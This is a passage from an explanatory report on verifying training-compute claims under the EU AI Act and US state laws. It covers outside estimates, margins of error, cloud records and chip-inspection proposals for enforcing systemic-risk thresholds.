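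The EU also waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including the compute figures.

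The Commission can demand the records behind a compute figure, but the 36 people who would review them can't audit the training logs of every large model while also testing the models for danger. Most of the figures developers report will probably go unchecked unless something about them looks wrong.

### The official list

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its July announcement on enforcement covered the Scientific Panel, the new reporting tools and a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI content, but didn't mention a list of models. The Commission's page for providers explains how to submit a notification but doesn't link to a list.

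The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to publish the list. Its protection for trade secrets could justify omitting a model that the provider has reported to the Commission but not yet announced. Trade secrecy would be a weak reason to omit a model already on sale, because the entry could give only the model's name.

Without the official list, nobody outside the Commission and the companies can look up which models have systemic-risk status, so the public relies on outside counts such as Epoch AI's.

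### Reporting under American state laws

California and New York use a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and neither state requires developers to file a compute figure. Each company decides for itself whether its model is over the threshold, and the state sees the effects of that decision in the documents the company publishes or submits.

| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
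|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer file a compute figure? | Yes, when it notifies | No | No |
| Who can look into it? | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

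California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It also forbids large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't specifically forbid false statements about compute. In 2025, Anthropic publicly denied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was over 10^26 FLOP. If a company made such a denial and it turned out to be false, it isn't clear that the denial alone would break the law.

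A large developer that wrongly treated a model as below the threshold would more likely be penalized for what it then failed to do, such as publish a transparency report. To prove the violation, the attorney general would have to obtain the training records and show that the total exceeded 10^26 operations. A training run of that size costs about $140 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 1% of that. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the EU's maximum for a company of the same size would still be much higher.

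New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements. The state's oversight office could also develop some expertise in checking developers' claims, which California's law leaves mostly to its attorney general. But without compute figures, the office would have to notice on its own that a company had wrongly left a model out.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese article on how the law treats unreleased models. The article describes annual third-party audits as one of the indirect ways state laws cover training. An auditor with access to a company's records could confirm a compute total in a way that no outside tracker can, if the audit included checking that total.

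## Whether outside estimates can replace developers' reports

Some of a regulator's tasks require much more certainty about compute than others. An outside estimate is good enough to identify a model that its developer may have failed to report, and to justify asking the developer about it. It can only roughly check the developer's answer, and it can't prove on its own that the developer broke the law.

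| Task | Certainty needed | Is an outside estimate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an unreported model | A reason to suspect that it is above the threshold | Usually, if the model is public |
| Justifying an information request | A link to checking compliance | Yes |
| Checking a declared figure | An error smaller than the misreporting the regulator wants to catch | Only for very large discrepancies |
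| Proving a breach | Evidence that holds up after the developer has answered it | No |

### Finding a model and asking about it

The EU's Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, must agree (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)). On a plain reading, "reason to suspect" is a weaker standard than "more likely than not". The panel could therefore issue an alert about a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates has about a 49% chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP. A mistaken alert would take up some of the AI Office's time and create some paperwork for the developer.

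Missing models are a bigger problem at this stage than wrong estimates. Epoch AI expects its counts to miss more models as the largest training runs exceed a threshold by wider margins, and the missing models will tend to be just over the threshold.

The Commission can request information from a provider without waiting for an alert. Article 91, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, lets it ask for any information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The Scientific Panel must substantiate its case if it wants the Commission to send a request, and a published estimate with its inputs would help.

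Even a poor outside estimate can justify a request from the Commission for a developer's own figure. Providers of closed general-purpose models, a class that starts at about 10^23 FLOP, have to document their training compute even if it is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but gives the estimate its lowest confidence label, which means the true figure could be as low as 4.8 × 10^23. Nobody outside Alibaba can say whether the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. But it is almost certainly above 10^23, so if Alibaba offers it in the EU, the company should have the exact figure on file and the Commission can ask for it.

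Developers in California don't file compute figures, so there are no reported figures for outside estimates to replace. The attorney general could still use an outside estimate to decide whom to investigate. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and for now they mostly can't. None of Epoch AI's current estimates puts a model above 10^26 operations with 95% confidence.

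### How precise each figure is

The EU allows a provider's figure to be off by 30%, but the best outside estimates are off by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research that compared estimates from hardware use with estimates from counting operations. The two usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. Both methods can be wrong even when they agree, so this comparison may make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31.

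The table applies each margin to the estimates for Grok 4, at 50 times the EU threshold, and Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 times the threshold, although both estimates have the factor-of-31 label.

| Margin of error | Grok 4 (5.0e26) | Qwen3-Max (1.5e25) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5e26 to 6.5e26 | 1.1e25 to 2.0e25 |
| Factor of 2 | 2.5e26 to 1.0e27 | 7.5e24 to 3.0e25 |
| Factor of 3 | 1.7e26 to 1.5e27 | 5.0e24 to 4.5e25 |
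| Factor of 10 | 5.0e25 to 5.0e27 | 1.5e24 to 1.5e26 |
| Factor of 31 | 1.6e25 to 1.6e28 | 4.8e23 to 4.7e26 |

Grok 4 is above the EU's 10^25 threshold in every row, so a more precise figure would not change its classification. Qwen3-Max is clearly above that threshold only with a 30% margin of error, and only Alibaba can provide a figure that precise. Under California's 10^26 threshold, Grok 4 is also uncertain, because its range extends below the threshold in the last two rows.

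Epoch AI's ranges and the 30% margin aren't strictly comparable. The ranges should contain the true figure nine times out of ten, while the 30% margin is a limit that the provider has to meet in its own best judgement.

Later disclosures by developers would be the best test of outside estimates, but they are often too vague to show how large the error was. For example, when Anthropic denied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a 10^26 model, it didn't say how far off the newsletter's figure was. If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is right, the newsletter's figure was too high by a factor of at least three.

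Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for GPT-4.5 is 5.9 times its 2025 estimate, so at least one of the two must be off by a factor of 2.4 or more.

For models with published figures, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error can be very small when a full technical description is available. In a worked example, Epoch AI calculates 210 million parameters for the model in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which reports 213 million. Developers of closed models don't publish the details needed for such a calculation.

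### Checking a declared figure

A developer whose model is just above the threshold needs only a small lie to get under it. If a model took 1.5e25 FLOP, its developer could get below 10^25 by understating the total by slightly more than a third, which no outside estimate could detect. A reasonably good outside estimate would expose a developer that declared 9e24 FLOP for a model that took 2e26, because the declared figure would be too low by a factor of 22.

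Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two totals, one based on hardware use and one on the number of parameters and the amount of data. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two, or any conflict with other information from the provider, as evidence of non-compliance. A factor of ten is loose, since the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two. If the AI Office used the same test to compare declared figures with outside estimates, a developer could declare 9.9e24 for a model estimated at 9e25 and still pass. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, 23 of the 25 models with an estimate are below 9e25.

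Energy use offers another check, because the AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Epoch AI estimates power draw by multiplying the 700 watts of an H100 chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours and uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. A provider that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 30 gigawatt-hours would need to explain why it used more than three times the expected energy. Very low utilisation could account for the difference, so this check also catches only large discrepancies.

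Erben and colleagues concede that cross-checks like these can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the numbers and can make them agree. Direct verification would require access to the hardware.

They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Performance is harder to fake than declared compute because it doesn't depend on the provider's paperwork. But Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency varies widely, so many of the models flagged this way would simply be efficient.

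### Proving a breach

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and provide the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A provider accused based on an outside estimate could reply with its training logs, which are much better evidence. If it refused to provide them, the Commission could fine it for the refusal without proving the compute total.

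The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. It can then keep a model off the market based on a "prima facie finding", meaning that the evidence points to a breach but has not been fully tested. An outside estimate might contribute to such a finding, but a missing notification would rarely be an emergency in itself.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. The weights would give the exact number of parameters, one of the two inputs for counting operations, but the other, the amount of training data, would still have to come from the provider's records.

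### What outsiders can't see

Some of the facts that matter legally leave no public trace, so better estimation methods wouldn't help.

Outside estimates can't establish when a developer knew that its model would exceed the threshold, which is the date that starts the two-week deadline for notification. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of the training compute when it plans the infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training, and a reliable figure when it commits the chips, a few days to two weeks before. They recommend treating the developer as knowing from that commitment onward. Training then takes another two to six months. An outsider who first sees the model at release can't tell whether the developer knew a week or a year before training began. Only budgets, chip reservations and internal plans would show that.

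Outsiders also cannot see how much compute a developer spends on synthetic data. Suppose a developer generates training text with a 200-billion-parameter model and keeps a trillion tokens. If it keeps one response in ten, generating the text takes about 4e24 FLOP. If it keeps one in a hundred, generation takes about 4e25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU threshold. The finished dataset is the same size in both cases. Erben and colleagues advised against counting this compute, partly because rejection rates vary so much, but under the Commission's guidelines it counts when the data is private.

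Unreleased models have no test scores, and outsiders can't find them by looking for unexplained chip use because estimates of chip use are too imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. That range spans about 1.5 million H100s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in four and a half hours.

### The weaknesses of self-reports

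Developers know all these facts, but a developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to report a low figure, since a total below 10^25 spares it the systemic-risk duties. In public, developers can have a reason to claim a high figure instead. xAI, for example, said it trained Grok-3 with around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. If a company made a claim like that and then declared a low total, the AI Office could ask it to explain the difference.

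The developer also chooses how to calculate compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the standard formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation that accounts for long training texts gives 4.06e25. A difference of about 6% would move a model from 9.6e24 to 1.02e25, across the 1e25 threshold. Both figures are well within the 30% margin, so a provider could defend either.

Hardware-based totals leave more room for error. Chips can typically process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a provider that trained in 8-bit but calculated with the 16-bit speed could report half the true total. Some training runs mix the two formats, and a provider's records may not show how much of the work used each. Erben and colleagues propose that providers assume the faster format in such cases, which makes the total too high instead of too low.

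Even an honest provider may struggle to document its total compute. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues think submitting a log for every chip would be unwieldy. They suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster, which are easier to handle but give an auditor less to check.

Nobody outside the company routinely checks what a developer reports. The company also makes the initial decision about which of its models the rules cover. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to confirm which models are currently subject to the requirements and to document their reasoning. Those documents would be useful to an investigator, but they start as the company's own account.

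### Records from cloud companies

Heim and Koessler say that one advantage of training compute is that outsiders can verify it. To do so, outsiders would need better evidence than public estimates, and the most promising source is the cloud companies that rent chips to developers. For billing and maintenance, these companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Thousands of chips with fast connections, all in use for weeks, suggest a large training run.

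Such records give an upper limit on a model's training compute, because a customer may divide its chips among several projects. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed about 3e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If a quarter of that went into one model, the model would be below the EU threshold. More detailed data on the chips' activity would narrow the estimate, but the developer could still split a run between several cloud companies.

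Cloud records would be a better check on some developers than on others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three have also invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they aren't entirely disinterested. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies, so their cloud records would also be self-reported.

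The EU's legal power to demand these records is unclear, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm its compute total. Developers with nothing to hide would be the most likely to take part.

To find runs that nobody has declared, a regulator would need to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules, like those banks follow to prevent money laundering, under which cloud companies would identify anyone renting more than a set amount of compute. Regulators could also map large clusters from public announcements, chip sales, energy use or satellite images. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a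 tenth of that size can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so a map for enforcing the EU threshold would need to include much smaller sites. The map would show only who could have trained a large model, so the regulator would still depend on cloud records or whistleblowers for evidence that somebody did.

### Inspecting the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system to check training runs without relying on the developer's word. Software built into each chip would copy the model weights in its memory at random moments and save a fingerprint of each copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and test whether the training described in the transcript would have produced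 those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

An inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a run, so larger runs require fewer inspections. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. This assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. By the same formula, checking a single company with OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would take about 13,000 inspections a year, or 13 inspectors.

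The guarantee covers only runs that use at least twice the compute limit. Weights saved before a run reaches the limit do not show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and a run that barely exceeds the limit leaves little time for a chip to save a copy that does. To be confident of catching runs of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set the limit at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also catch some runs below the legal threshold.

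Several parts of the system didn't exist when Shavit proposed it. Developers and others had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. There was also no reliable way to tell training apart from other work done on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computing as the original, and developers would want to keep their data and weights secret during any check. Two years later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology was still unavailable and that a full system would need a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

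### How developers might react

If the EU treated a credible outside estimate above 10^25 FLOP as correct unless the developer showed otherwise, developers could respond by publishing less. Many of Epoch AI's estimates depend on details that companies chose to publish, such as token counts, remarks about cost and comparisons with earlier models. Company lawyers would probably stop these disclosures if they could be used as evidence. Developers could also make a model deliberately underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, although they have little reason to make a product look worse to customers.

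Other developers might publish figures to correct the estimates. Anthropic did something like this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without any legal pressure. For example, three models might each have an outside estimate of 1.5e25 but true totals of 6e24, 9e24 and 2e25. The developers of the first two could escape the stricter duties by publishing their totals. If both did and the third developer stayed silent, people would reasonably suspect that the third model was over the threshold.

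Some developers below the threshold might also withhold their compute figures. A company that matched its rivals with 6e24 FLOP might accept the extra duties to avoid revealing how little compute it needed. It could also send its figure only to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential. That would settle the legal question, but the public estimate would remain wrong.

Developers would also have a reason to correct estimates that were too high, but not ones that were too low. Over time, most of the remaining errors would be underestimates, and the public count would fall below the true number even if the original estimates had been right on average.

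Giving outside estimates legal weight could also change how trackers behave. Epoch AI can now list a model on thin evidence because a mistake does little harm. If a listing could bring legal duties, companies would challenge it, and Epoch AI would have reason to publish only the estimates it could defend in detail. It would probably start by removing the ten entries it calls speculative, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
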